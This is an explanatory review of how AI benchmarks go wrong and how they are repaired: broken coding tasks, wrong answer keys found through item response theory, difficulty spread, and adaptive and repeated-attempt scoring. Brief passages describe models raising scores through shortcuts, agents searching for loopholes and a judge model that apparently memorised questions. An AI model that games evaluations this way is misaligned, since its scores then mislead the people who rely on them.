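An automated check of the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its software environment, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the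 automated check had passed.

Some hidden tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI says these flaws arose because programmers had written the descriptions and tests to help one another with particular changes, often after long discussions, and not as self-contained exam questions.

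If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 70% can give meaningful results. A model can still score above 70% by passing broken tasks, and OpenAI doesn't present 70% as a ceiling. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively.

Faults in a benchmark can raise a score as well as lower it, for example when tests check too little. But such tests explain only some of these passes. The agents gave weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with a different main fault by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or seen the original code in training, or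 the reviewers may have been too strict.

### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Expert checks are expensive, but models' answers can help identify which answer keys to check. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones do, but they may match a wrong key less often because they are more likely to give the correct answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. They used a four-parameter version of the item response formula:

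P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The new parameter, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key. The researchers fitted the formula to each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared how well the two curves matched the results. For a four-option question with c = 0.25, the first curve rises from 25% to 100% as ability increases, while the second falls from 25% to zero. If the falling curve fits better, the key may be wrong.

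They applied the method to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, which did not include Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. In one about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as the better of two was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of all 874 questions for which the falling curve fitted better, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions.

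These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models to decide whether each answer key was wrong. If those models shared a mistake with the stronger models in the test, the method would be credited for flagging a correct key. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, also did well. By the same standard, 91.5% of its top 200 questions had wrong keys.

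Some errors in the answer keys of GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had spread to newer benchmarks that reused their questions. Agreement with wrong keys can also show that a model has learned the benchmark instead of the subject. One highly ranked model for judging answers agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark.

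The method would have been of little use when Humanity's Last Exam came out. If every model fails a question, there is no rise or fall in the success rate to fit, and Land and Bikel note that a low value of d can also mean that a question is too hard for even the best models. The method also works poorly for exact-answer questions, which make up 76% of the exam. If the key is wrong, a weak model will almost never match it by chance, so the success rate starts near zero and has no room to fall as models improve. For these questions, a better warning sign would be several strong models independently giving the same answer, different from the key.

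Aiming for near-zero scores therefore makes errors in the answer key more common and harder to find. These errors get easier to find as models improve, but by then people may have been using the scores for a year or more.

### Whether to launch with very low scores

Benchmark makers often hear that models' scores at launch should be as low as possible. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, gives this advice in *How to Build Good Benchmarks*. Low initial scores leave more room to measure progress, and a benchmark on which models already score 80% may soon be useless.

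Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42, argues against aiming for a score near zero in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* Suppose a benchmark's makers test one model on a set of questions and keep only the 30% it fails. They can then announce a score of 0%. If models' errors were completely independent, a new model of the same ability would score 70% on the kept questions, which would look like a huge improvement even though the new model was no better.

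Goel accepts that errors are not really independent, but even partial independence would exaggerate progress. For example, a model might always solve 60 of 100 questions, never solve 20, and have an even chance on each of the other 20. It would fail the 20 it never solves and about 10 of the others, or about 30 in total. A new model with exactly the same strengths and weaknesses would solve about 5 of those 30, so the score on them would rise from 0% to 17% without any progress.

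The early results on Humanity's Last Exam show a small effect of this kind. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used to filter the questions, scored 8.5%, about the same as o1, which was. If the models' errors had been close to independent, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored far higher. The filter had mostly selected questions that were too hard for models of that generation or had faulty answer keys. The later rise towards 50% is too large to be explained by lucky reruns, although the scores alone don't show how much of it reflects broader academic ability.

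Goel also objects that a low score doesn't show what a model would have to learn to raise it. People will look for the easiest way to improve the score, which may not involve the ability in the benchmark's name. At least half the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, can be answered without the image. PostTrainBench tests whether AI can automate AI research by having AI agents improve small models within ten hours. The best agents mostly train the small model on reasoning written by a stronger model, which wouldn't help anyone trying to build the strongest model.

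Goel therefore recommends building benchmarks whose scores stay low even after someone has tried hard to raise them. Makers can train a small model on similar questions, improve the prompts, or ask a coding agent to look for loopholes. If the score jumps, they should find out why before release. These tests would expose shortcuts that raise scores, but makers would still need experts to catch wrong answer keys, which lower them. Goel also notes that Press's post recommends some similar precautions, though less prominently. Goel and Press differ mainly on whether the launch score itself should be the goal.

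### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model also solved the only problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

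Tier 4's low launch score left room to measure a great deal of progress, which supports Press's advice, but it didn't make the benchmark last long. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, while the best models were still struggling to pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam about 14 months after its launch. MMLU-Pro started much higher, with GPT-4o at 72.6%, yet it still had some room for improvement two years later. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how fast models improve at its particular tasks, which can't be predicted from its launch score.

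Starting at 5% also caused a floor effect at first. A score of 97.6% is consistent with one failure among 41 or 42 problems. On a test of that size, 5% is only two problems, so one lucky answer could change the ranking. A very low starting score is more useful for noticing when a new ability appears than for comparing today's models.

The rise to 97.6% looks like the rapid growth that Goel warns about, but chance selection probably doesn't explain most of it. An improvement that came only from rerunning unlucky failures would appear with the next model of similar ability and then stop well short of 100%, unless errors were almost independent. The result can't settle Goel's question about shortcuts, because a correct final answer doesn't show whether the model used the mathematics that the problem's author had in mind.

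The near-perfect score shows that few wrong answer keys remain in the revised version, since a model that solved a problem correctly would be marked wrong if the key was wrong. It is weaker evidence about the July 2025 version, because Epoch AI may have corrected or removed faulty problems in between. At a score of 5%, nobody could have told from the results how many of the unsolved problems were hard and how many were broken.

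## Twenty-five benchmarks compared: the spread of difficulty behind an average

An average score doesn't show how many of a benchmark's items are easy or hard. That mix affects how far apart two models score, and sometimes which one scores higher. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the mix in 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. By their measures, 10 were far from an even spread of difficulty, and 8 had no items across a wide range of difficulty. Both counts depend on the assumption that every item has a place on a single difficulty scale, and on how the researchers stretched that scale.

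### How the mix weights a score

Sun and colleagues give each item a difficulty z between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). A model's success rate on items of difficulty z is s(z). On a benchmark with n items, the model's expected score is

score = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n

Each item counts equally, so a range of difficulty with many items affects the score more than a range with few. The gap between two models' scores is the average of their gaps on the individual items. The table shows how this can affect the scores of two invented models.

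| Test | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items only | 95% | 85% |
| Hard items only | 30% | 50% |
| 80% easy items, 20% hard | 82% | 78% |
| 40% easy items, 60% hard | 56% | 64% |

Model X scores 10 points higher than model Y on easy items and 20 points lower on hard ones. X therefore leads by 4 points on the mostly easy test and trails by 8 on the mostly hard one. The two tie when a third of the items are hard, because there are then twice as many easy items as hard ones.

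This reversal could not happen if the item response formula were exactly right. In the formula's one- and two-parameter forms, a model with more ability has a better chance on every item (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*). A different mix of items can therefore change the size of a lead but not which model leads. X and Y can swap places only if hard items also require something else that Y does better, such as long calculations without errors. Sun and colleagues' theory allows such pairs because s(z) can have any shape, but the formula they use to estimate difficulty does not.

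### Distance from the intended mix

Sun and colleagues compare a benchmark with the mix of difficulties its makers intended by calculating the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the items would have to move along the scale, on average, to match that mix. If the intended mix is an even spread, one can sort the n difficulties, compare them in order with the midpoints of n equal intervals, and average the differences. For four items with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The differences are 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, so the distance is about 0.24.

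This distance limits how much a benchmark can distort a comparison. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes along the scale. Then

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × distance

If a model's lead on the intended mix is larger than L × distance, the same model must also lead on the benchmark.

Suppose X leads Y by 10 points on the easiest items and trails by 20 on the hardest, and the gap changes steadily in between. L is then 30 points, and Y leads by 5 points on an even spread of difficulty. MATH-500 has a distance of 0.164, so a benchmark like it could shift the gap by at most 4.9 points, and Y would still lead by at least 0.1 points. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, has a distance of 0.178, so a benchmark like it could shift the gap by 5.3 points and put X ahead by 0.3.

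In practice, testers have to estimate L, and models' answers vary from run to run. To allow for this with 95% confidence, Sun and colleagues' formula adds 4.3 points to the limit for 500 items with eight attempts each, and 8.8 points for 30 items with 32 attempts each.

### Improvements that fall into a gap

The other measure is the largest gap between neighbouring items on the scale. Suppose a benchmark has items at 0.40 and 0.58 but none in between. After more training, a model gets much better at problems between 0.42 and 0.56 and no better at any others, so its success rate on every item in the benchmark stays the same. Running the benchmark a thousand times would measure those rates very precisely but would not reveal the improvement.

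Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an improvement covers a range no wider than the largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the tester repeats each item. A wider range must contain at least one item, so enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

The worst case is an improvement that starts and stops abruptly within the gap, but under the one-parameter formula, a rise in ability improves a model's chances on every item. If a gap is two units wide on the ability scale and a model's ability is in the middle, a rise of 0.5 in ability increases the model's success rate by 12 points on an item in the middle of the gap, and by 9 and 11 points on the existing items at its edges. The benchmark would therefore detect the improvement almost as well as one without the gap.

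### What the researchers found

Sun and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on the 21 benchmarks that don't involve agents. The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Qwen3.5, with 397 billion. To choose them, the researchers divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted every item between 4 and 32 times. For the four agent benchmarks, the researchers used existing results for 15 to 66 models.

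The researchers estimated difficulty with the one-parameter formula, adding a guessing rate for multiple-choice items. The estimates hardly depended on any one of the 12 models. When they left one out, the new estimates still correlated at 0.91 or higher with the originals.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
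| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |

Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a largest gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval was in both groups. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and one logic test was left out of the first group because its distance was 0.099.

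MATH-500 has no very large gap in difficulty, but its items are concentrated in part of the scale, so its average mostly reflects performance there. AIME's items are more evenly spread, but there are only 30 each year, and the five largest gaps cover about half the scale.

The AIME gaps are close to what one would expect from such a short test. If 30 items had random difficulties across the whole scale, the largest gap would average about 0.14, and the five largest would add up to about 0.46. Sun and colleagues reply, correctly, that a gap in a short benchmark is still a gap, but its cause is then mainly the number of items, not how the items were chosen. MATH-500 is more unusual, because its largest gap is four times the average of about 0.014 expected from 500 random items.

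### Whether difficulty is a single scale

Models can differ in ways that have little to do with difficulty. Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard items. Two variants of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, had scores only seven correct answers apart, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on a logic task.

Another pair of models differed by four right answers on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One model scored about 30 points higher when the right option was A, and about 35 points lower when it was C. Sorting the questions by difficulty would mix these groups and hide the pattern.

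The order of difficulty can also change with the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same questions. With the two-parameter formula, the average rank correlation between languages was only 0.48 on a mathematics test and 0.47 on MMLU.

A single scale may still be a useful approximation. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that one ability could dominate because language models are all trained to predict internet text. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated one ability for MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and another for all its other subjects. Using two abilities predicted the models' answers better than using one, but the two correlated at 0.965. A single scale would therefore be adequate for comparing models of very different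 ability, but less reliable for models of similar ability.

The tests in Sun and colleagues can't settle whether there is more than one ability. A standard statistical criterion favoured the one-parameter formula over the two-parameter one for 21 of the 25 benchmarks, but both formulas assume a single ability. When the researchers allowed two or three abilities, most estimates for the smaller benchmarks were unstable, and the calculations for the larger ones did not finish reliably. Twelve models are probably too few to reveal a second ability even if there is one.

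### The case for an even spread

When a benchmark's makers haven't said which levels of difficulty matter, Sun and colleagues compare it with an even spread. Suppose one model leads by 20 points in one half of the difficulty scale and ties in the other, so its average lead is 10 points. If 70% of the items are in the easy half, the benchmark shows a lead of 14 points when the model is better on easy items and 6 when it is better on hard ones. An even spread shows 10 points in both cases. They prove that every other mix does worse than an even spread in the worst case, but they don't claim that an even spread is best when makers know what they want to measure.

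The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because it defines the average lead by giving equal lengths of the scale equal weight. Stretching the scale changes which sets of items count as evenly spread. For example, replacing every difficulty z with z² would keep the items in the same order, but a benchmark that was perfectly even before would now have a distance of 0.167, slightly more than MATH-500 has on the original scale. Following the same proof would then mean choosing a mix with more hard items.

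Measurement experts disagree about whether one version of the ability scale is more meaningful than another. Wallmark and Wiberg call the usual scale "inherently arbitrary". Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, transformed the scale to remove an inconvenient correlation between difficulty and discrimination. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) finds the literature contradictory but accepts that, under the right conditions, equal distances on the scale are comparable. Even if equal distances are comparable, someone choosing a model may care much more about some difficulty levels than others.

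Another problem is that Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark separately, setting its easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1. A benchmark whose items are all easy could therefore seem to have a perfectly even spread of difficulty. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 11 benchmarks on a common scale and found that the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the top models had abilities well above 3. Rescaling each benchmark separately would hide this shortage of hard items.

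Rescaling also gives unusual items a lot of influence. Suppose an evenly spread benchmark gains one item that is twice as far from the easiest item as the previous hardest was. After rescaling, all the old items fall in the lower half of the scale. The distance from an even spread jumps from about zero to about 0.25, and the largest gap becomes 0.5, although the old items have not changed.

An even spread also reduces precision, as with the exams with equal averages, so the better choice depends on which models the maker wants to compare.

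Sun and colleagues have some evidence that removing items from crowded difficulty ranges helps. They removed items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to spread its difficulty more evenly, then compared how it ranked the 12 models with how the other seven benchmarks ranked them. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random left it at 0.895. But about 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight showed no change. With only 12 models to rank, this is weak support for a general rule.

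### BenchFill: rewriting items to fill gaps

Sun and colleagues also introduce BenchFill, which has a language model rewrite existing items to fill the gaps. BenchFill targets the difficulty of one new item, normally the midpoint of the largest gap, whereas BeTaL targets an average score.

In each round, the program picks the four items closest to that midpoint and prompts MiniMax-M2.7 to write four variants of each. The prompt includes the original item, the requested difficulty and up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties. GPT-5.4 checks the answers. The test models then attempt the valid variants, and the program estimates each variant's difficulty from the results and the models' previously estimated abilities. It can use these variants as starting points in the next round. The search ends after eight rounds, or earlier if a variant comes within 0.01 of the requested difficulty.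 At least three human experts then check the selected variant.

The researchers added three items to each of eight benchmarks. On average, this reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33%. Items exactly at the midpoints would have reduced it by 35%. A simpler search, which rewrote randomly chosen items and used the same number of variants, reduced it by 18%.

The selected items missed the requested difficulty by 0.005 on average, one-tenth of the simpler search's error. The true errors are probably larger, as they were for BeTaL's best trials.

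BenchFill keeps content relevant by staying close to the original items. In one original problem, the solver must find the largest number of white rooks that fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with six black rooks, if every rook may attack only rooks of the other colour. The variant has a 9 × 9 board and seven black rooks. Its measured difficulty is 0.886, compared with 0.864 for the original.

The experts approved all 24 selected items, but they checked whether the items were correct, not whether they tested the same ability. Close variants also add less information than new problems, because a model that can solve one will often solve the other. This matters most for AMC23, a set of problems from an American school contest. Sun and colleagues expanded it from 40 items to 80, so half of the new version is rewritten problems.

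In another experiment, they gave three models extra training meant to improve them near a gap in one of the AIME tests. Each model attempted every item 32 times both before and after the training. None of the three gains was statistically significant on the original 30 items, but all three became significant when the test included one BenchFill item.

Nearly all of the gain came from the added items, according to the published averages. On AIME 2026, Llama-3.1-8B gained only two right answers in 960 attempts at the original items, but it went from never solving the new item to solving it in all 32 attempts. The other two models gained 23 and 27 right answers on their new items. If ability had risen along a smooth scale, neighbouring items should have become easier too. These jumps look more like learning to solve one kind of problem. The experiment shows that an extra item can reveal a narrow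 improvement, but not that ordinary training often produces improvements that fit inside a gap.

### AutoBencher: searching for topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searches for new topics instead of filling gaps between existing items. It aims for questions that are important, hard and new, and that separate models by score. It defines each of these goals as a quantity that a program can calculate.

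| Goal | Measure |
|---|---|
| Importance | The topic is on a list of important topics, or passes a test such as a minimum number of Wikipedia views |
| Difficulty | The best model's error rate |
| Separation | The average distance between the models' scores and their mean |
| Novelty | 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' scores and the scores predicted from older benchmarks |

Among the topics that count as important, AutoBencher picks the one with the highest value of

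novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

The weight of 10 puts the three measures on similar scales. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions about each. A test model answers the questions, and GPT-4 receives the scores before it proposes more topics.

GPT-4 can also use Wikipedia articles for factual questions, a translation system for other languages and Python libraries for mathematics, none of which the tested models have. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without the articles, the best models answered all of them correctly.

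The best model's error rate rose from 10% on MMLU's history questions to 44% on AutoBencher's, and from 6% to 32% in economics. Two results contradict the paper's claim that its improvements hold in every domain. The best model's error rate fell from 61% to 11% on multilingual questions, and the new mathematics questions separated models less well than the old ones.

The reported gains in separation are also doubtful for factual questions. The paper lists scores for 17 models. By its own formula, their average distance from the mean in history is 6 points on AutoBencher's questions and 15 on MMLU's. The figures are 7 and 15 points in economics, and 9 and 13 in science. The new questions are harder, but these models' scores are less spread out on them.

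Some rankings changed a lot. Gemini Pro, for example, fell about ten places on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production associated with Henry Ford. But chance and wrong answer keys can also make a ranking look new. As a check, Li and colleagues asked people to write their own questions on the same topics. The human-written questions had similar novelty to AutoBencher's in science (0.39 for both) and economics (0.34 against 0.43), but much lower novelty in history (0.17 against 0.39). The best model failed only 13% to 27% of the human-written questions. Much of AutoBencher's difficulty therefore came from the questions GPT-4 wrote, not just the topics.

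Because AutoBencher moves to new topics, it can't rely on an existing benchmark to keep its content relevant. For factual and multilingual questions, it accepts only topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The researchers judged the relevance of mathematics topics themselves. A popular topic can still lead to an obscure question, such as one about the Permian extinction that asks for the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried sediment.

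Crowdworkers rated AutoBencher's economics questions slightly more important on average than MMLU's. They rated 12% of AutoBencher's questions critically important but 10% not important at all, compared with 3% and 2% for MMLU. Human checks found errors in about 5% of the answers. A search for low scores favours questions with wrong answer keys, as does the filter for Humanity's Last Exam.

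## Fluid Benchmarking and Humanity's First Exam: changing the selection or the scoring rule

A benchmark's makers can also keep the same questions but change which ones each model gets, or how many right answers count as a success. Fluid Benchmarking, a method from 2025, picks questions to suit each model and reports an estimate of its ability instead of a percentage. This makes results less noisy, but it can't help when a model is too strong for all the questions. Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, gives every model the same easy tasks and counts a task as a success only if the model succeeds repeatedly. This rule turns single-attempt scores of 96–98% into an average of 85.8%. Much of that drop only spreads the same differences over a wider range, but the rule also detects inconsistency that a single attempt would miss.

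### How Fluid Benchmarking picks the next question

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing, a method used to test people, to language models. They first estimated every item's difficulty and discrimination by fitting the two-parameter formula to each of six benchmarks, using the stored results of 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. An item that few of these models passed got a high difficulty.

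Fluid Benchmarking tests a new model the way an adaptive exam tests a person (Hofmann, 2025, *Fluid language model benchmarking*, a post for the Allen Institute for AI). It starts with an item of average difficulty. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability, treating the items' difficulties as fixed, and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that ability. It stops after a set number of items.

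The table follows two invented models through four items. All items have a discrimination of 2, and the program starts with a normal distribution for ability, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Step | Strong model: difficulty of the item | Answer | New estimate | Weak model: difficulty of the item | Answer | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.52 | 0 | Wrong | −0.52 |
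| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 | −0.5 | Wrong | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 | −0.9 | Right | −0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.40 | −0.6 | Right | −0.40 |

Both models got two of four items right, but their estimated abilities are 0.8 apart because the strong model's items were harder. As in adaptive exams for people, accuracy therefore can't be used to compare them, and a target score would be meaningless. Four items are too few to be sure which model is better, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.47.

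### What adaptive selection improved

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each model's training. They compared it with randomly selected items, scored either by accuracy or by an ability estimate. These comparisons show how much of any improvement comes from the ability estimate and how much from the choice of items.

Fluid Benchmarking measures validity with pairs of benchmarks that test a similar ability, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. The measure is the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its rank on the other. To measure variance, the paper adds up the sizes of the changes in a model's score from one point in training to the next and divides the total by the overall change from start to finish. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

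| Measure and number of items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rank, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in rank, 100 items | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Error in rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 100 items | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

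Most of the improvement in predicting ranks came from the ability estimate, and with 500 items, adaptive selection added almost nothing. The steadier training curves came mainly from adaptive selection. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking did better on both measures than random selection with 50 times as many items.

The fluctuation figures need some caution because a few extreme values may dominate the averages. The measure divides by a model's overall improvement, so a model that hardly improves during training gets a huge value. Scoring models by accuracy on the full benchmarks gave a fluctuation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, even though using every item removes the sampling noise.

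Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. In tests of 100 MMLU items, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01. Items with wrong answer keys usually have low discrimination, so Fluid Benchmarking rarely picks them.

A test can also stop early. For one model on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

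### When a model is outside the item bank's range

Fluid Benchmarking can't repair a ceiling effect, because it can only choose among existing items. Suppose the hardest items have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, and a new model has an ability of 5. The model would pass about 95% of even these items, so each answer would add little information. If it passes everything, its answers put no upper limit on the ability estimate, which then depends on what the program assumed at the start.

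Difficulties estimated from old models also become less useful. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the 102 models passed all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would quickly reach these items, and the program couldn't tell which were harder. They recommend regularly refitting the formula with newer results. Even then, the order of difficulty may differ between models, as it did for DeepSeek and Gemini on NOLLI's ciphers.

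The single ability scale can also hide an important change. When Hofmann and colleagues first tried one scale for all six benchmarks, Amber-6.7B's estimated ability on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, rose during training even though the model was getting worse at the test. The formula gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general upward trend. The researchers therefore fitted a separate scale to each benchmark, but the same problem could occur within a benchmark that covers several skills. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, adds that adaptive estimates are unstable when a few items carry very large weights. It advises testers to record every selection and check which content the chosen items cover.

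The two-parameter formula also has no term for guessing, although most of the six benchmarks are multiple choice. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, a model that guesses is right half the time, which is the success rate the method targets. Even so, with 100 WinoGrande items, the method's error in rank was 4.9, compared with 12.4 for random selection.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

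Benchmark makers could add new questions to the bank, but they normally need answers from many models to learn how hard each question is. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict difficulty from the question itself in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. "Amortized" means they do the work of estimating difficulty once, when they train the predictor, instead of repeating it for every question.

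The researchers collected 172 models' answers to questions from 22 data sets and used the one-parameter formula. A language model turned each question, with a short description of its data set, into a list of 4,096 numbers, from which a linear formula predicted the question's difficulty. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated directly from the answers.

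The researchers also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. They first trained it on existing questions labelled with their predicted difficulty, then rewarded it for new questions whose predicted difficulty was close to the request. For each request, the model writes 64 candidates, and the program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the request. The average error was 0.15 units for requests outside the training set. For a model with a 50% chance of passing, an error of that size changes the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

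That error is only the difference between the requested difficulty and the predicted difficulty. The same predictor was used to train the question writer and to pick the best of 64 candidates, so the questions' real difficulty was probably further from the request. BenchFill avoids this problem by running its candidate items on models. A predictor that works from the text may also miss what makes a question hard, or even impossible, as with the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

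As a check, Truong and colleagues used two question-writing models to generate 1,000 new questions each for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and had 35 models answer them. For the eight models that they hadn't used to estimate difficulty, abilities estimated from either new set correlated at about 0.81 with those estimated from the original questions. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. The result suggests that the new questions test something similar to the originals, but it doesn't show that they are as hard as requested.

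A larger question bank helps. In simulations with AIR-Bench's 5,236 questions, adaptive testing reached the researchers' 95% reliability standard after 31 questions. With a much smaller bank, 31 questions weren't enough to reach it.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) generate new items only when a model is outside the range of the nine models they used to calibrate their item bank. A program searches for items that the new model passes about half the time, then uses the nine calibration models' answers to place those items on the same scale as the bank. This works only if some of the calibration models sometimes pass the new items.

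### How Google DeepMind chose easy tasks

Humanity's First Exam is meant to consist of tasks that people find easy. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026, as Kelly (2026) announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. In one task, a model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that aren't steaming. The exam has 544 items in 136 families. Each family has an original item and three variants that change details, such as names or the layout of a picture, but require the same skill.

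*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) kept an original item only if models sometimes failed it and most people could solve it. Five models attempted each item four times, and at least one of the 20 attempts had to fail. At least three of four people had to solve the item. For each variant, at least one model from a panel of seven had to fail at least once. The researchers also removed 115 families with ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults.

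The rule for models is much looser than MMLU-Pro's. If all five models had a 97% chance of success on every attempt, an item would still have a 46% chance of producing the one failure required to keep it. The rule removed items that the models answered correctly on every attempt, but it didn't require the remaining items to be hard for them.

### One success, four successes and sixteen

Kelly and colleagues had each model attempt every item six times. If c of the six attempts are right, the three scores for that item are:

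- pass@1 = c/6, the chance that one attempt is right
- pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/15, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right
- pass^4 = C(c, 4)/15, the chance that all four are right

Here C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of m, which is zero if m is less than four. There are 15 ways to choose four out of six.

| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
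|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two more scores cover a whole family of four items, with four attempts at each item. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts is right. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the four items' pass^4 scores. They average both scores over the 136 families and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap.

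Occasional failures lower the strict measure sharply. A model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family right has an average pass@1 of 95.8% but a family pass^4 of 33.3%.

The five best models scored between 95.6% and 97.8% on single attempts. On the strict measure they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Family pass@4 was 100% for all five.

### Stretching the scale

Suppose a model has the same chance of passing every item and its attempts are independent. A model that scores 97% on single attempts then gets four in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time, and one that scores 98% does so 92.2% of the time. Requiring four correct attempts in a row therefore widens the gap between the two models from 1 point to 3.7 points.

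The wider gap contains no new information, because anyone could calculate the stricter scores from the single-attempt scores without running the models again. If a score s has a standard error e, then s⁴ has a standard error of about 4s³e. At a score of 97.5%, the standard error is also 3.7 times as large. The ranking stays the same, since s⁴ always rises with s.

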